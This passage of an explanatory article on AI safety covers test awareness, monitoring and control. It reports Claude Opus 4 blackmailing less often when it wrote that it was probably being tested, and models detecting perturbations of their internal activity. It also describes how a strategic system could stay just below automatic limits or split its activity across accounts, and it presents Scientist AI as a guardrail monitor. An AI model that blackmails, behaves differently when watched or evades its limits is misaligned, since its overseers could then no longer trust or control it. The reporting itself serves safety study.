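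Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A study on LawZero's research page suggests that models might also notice signs of training. The researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often did so with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances, randomly switching off parts of the network, during training. The study doesn't show that a model would behave differently after noticing such a disturbance.

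Developers can examine a model's internal workings, vary the consequences of its actions, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. These checks can also be useful for systems that don't plan, since Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to pass a test without predicting anything.

Automatic limits are useful for both kinds of system but have to suit the task. Knight's trading program needed an immediate stop, but halting an aircraft's controls or a power grid could cause an accident, so these systems need a safe way to keep operating when they reach a limit. A strategic system might also stay just below a limit or divide its activity among several accounts, so its operators would have to monitor the overall result as well as check for forbidden actions.

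A non-strategic system could help monitor a strategic one. Scientist AI, for example, could estimate the harm from each action an agent proposed and block the dangerous ones. TRT World reports that Bengio told the Guardian such a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero hopes to demonstrate its method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading agents.
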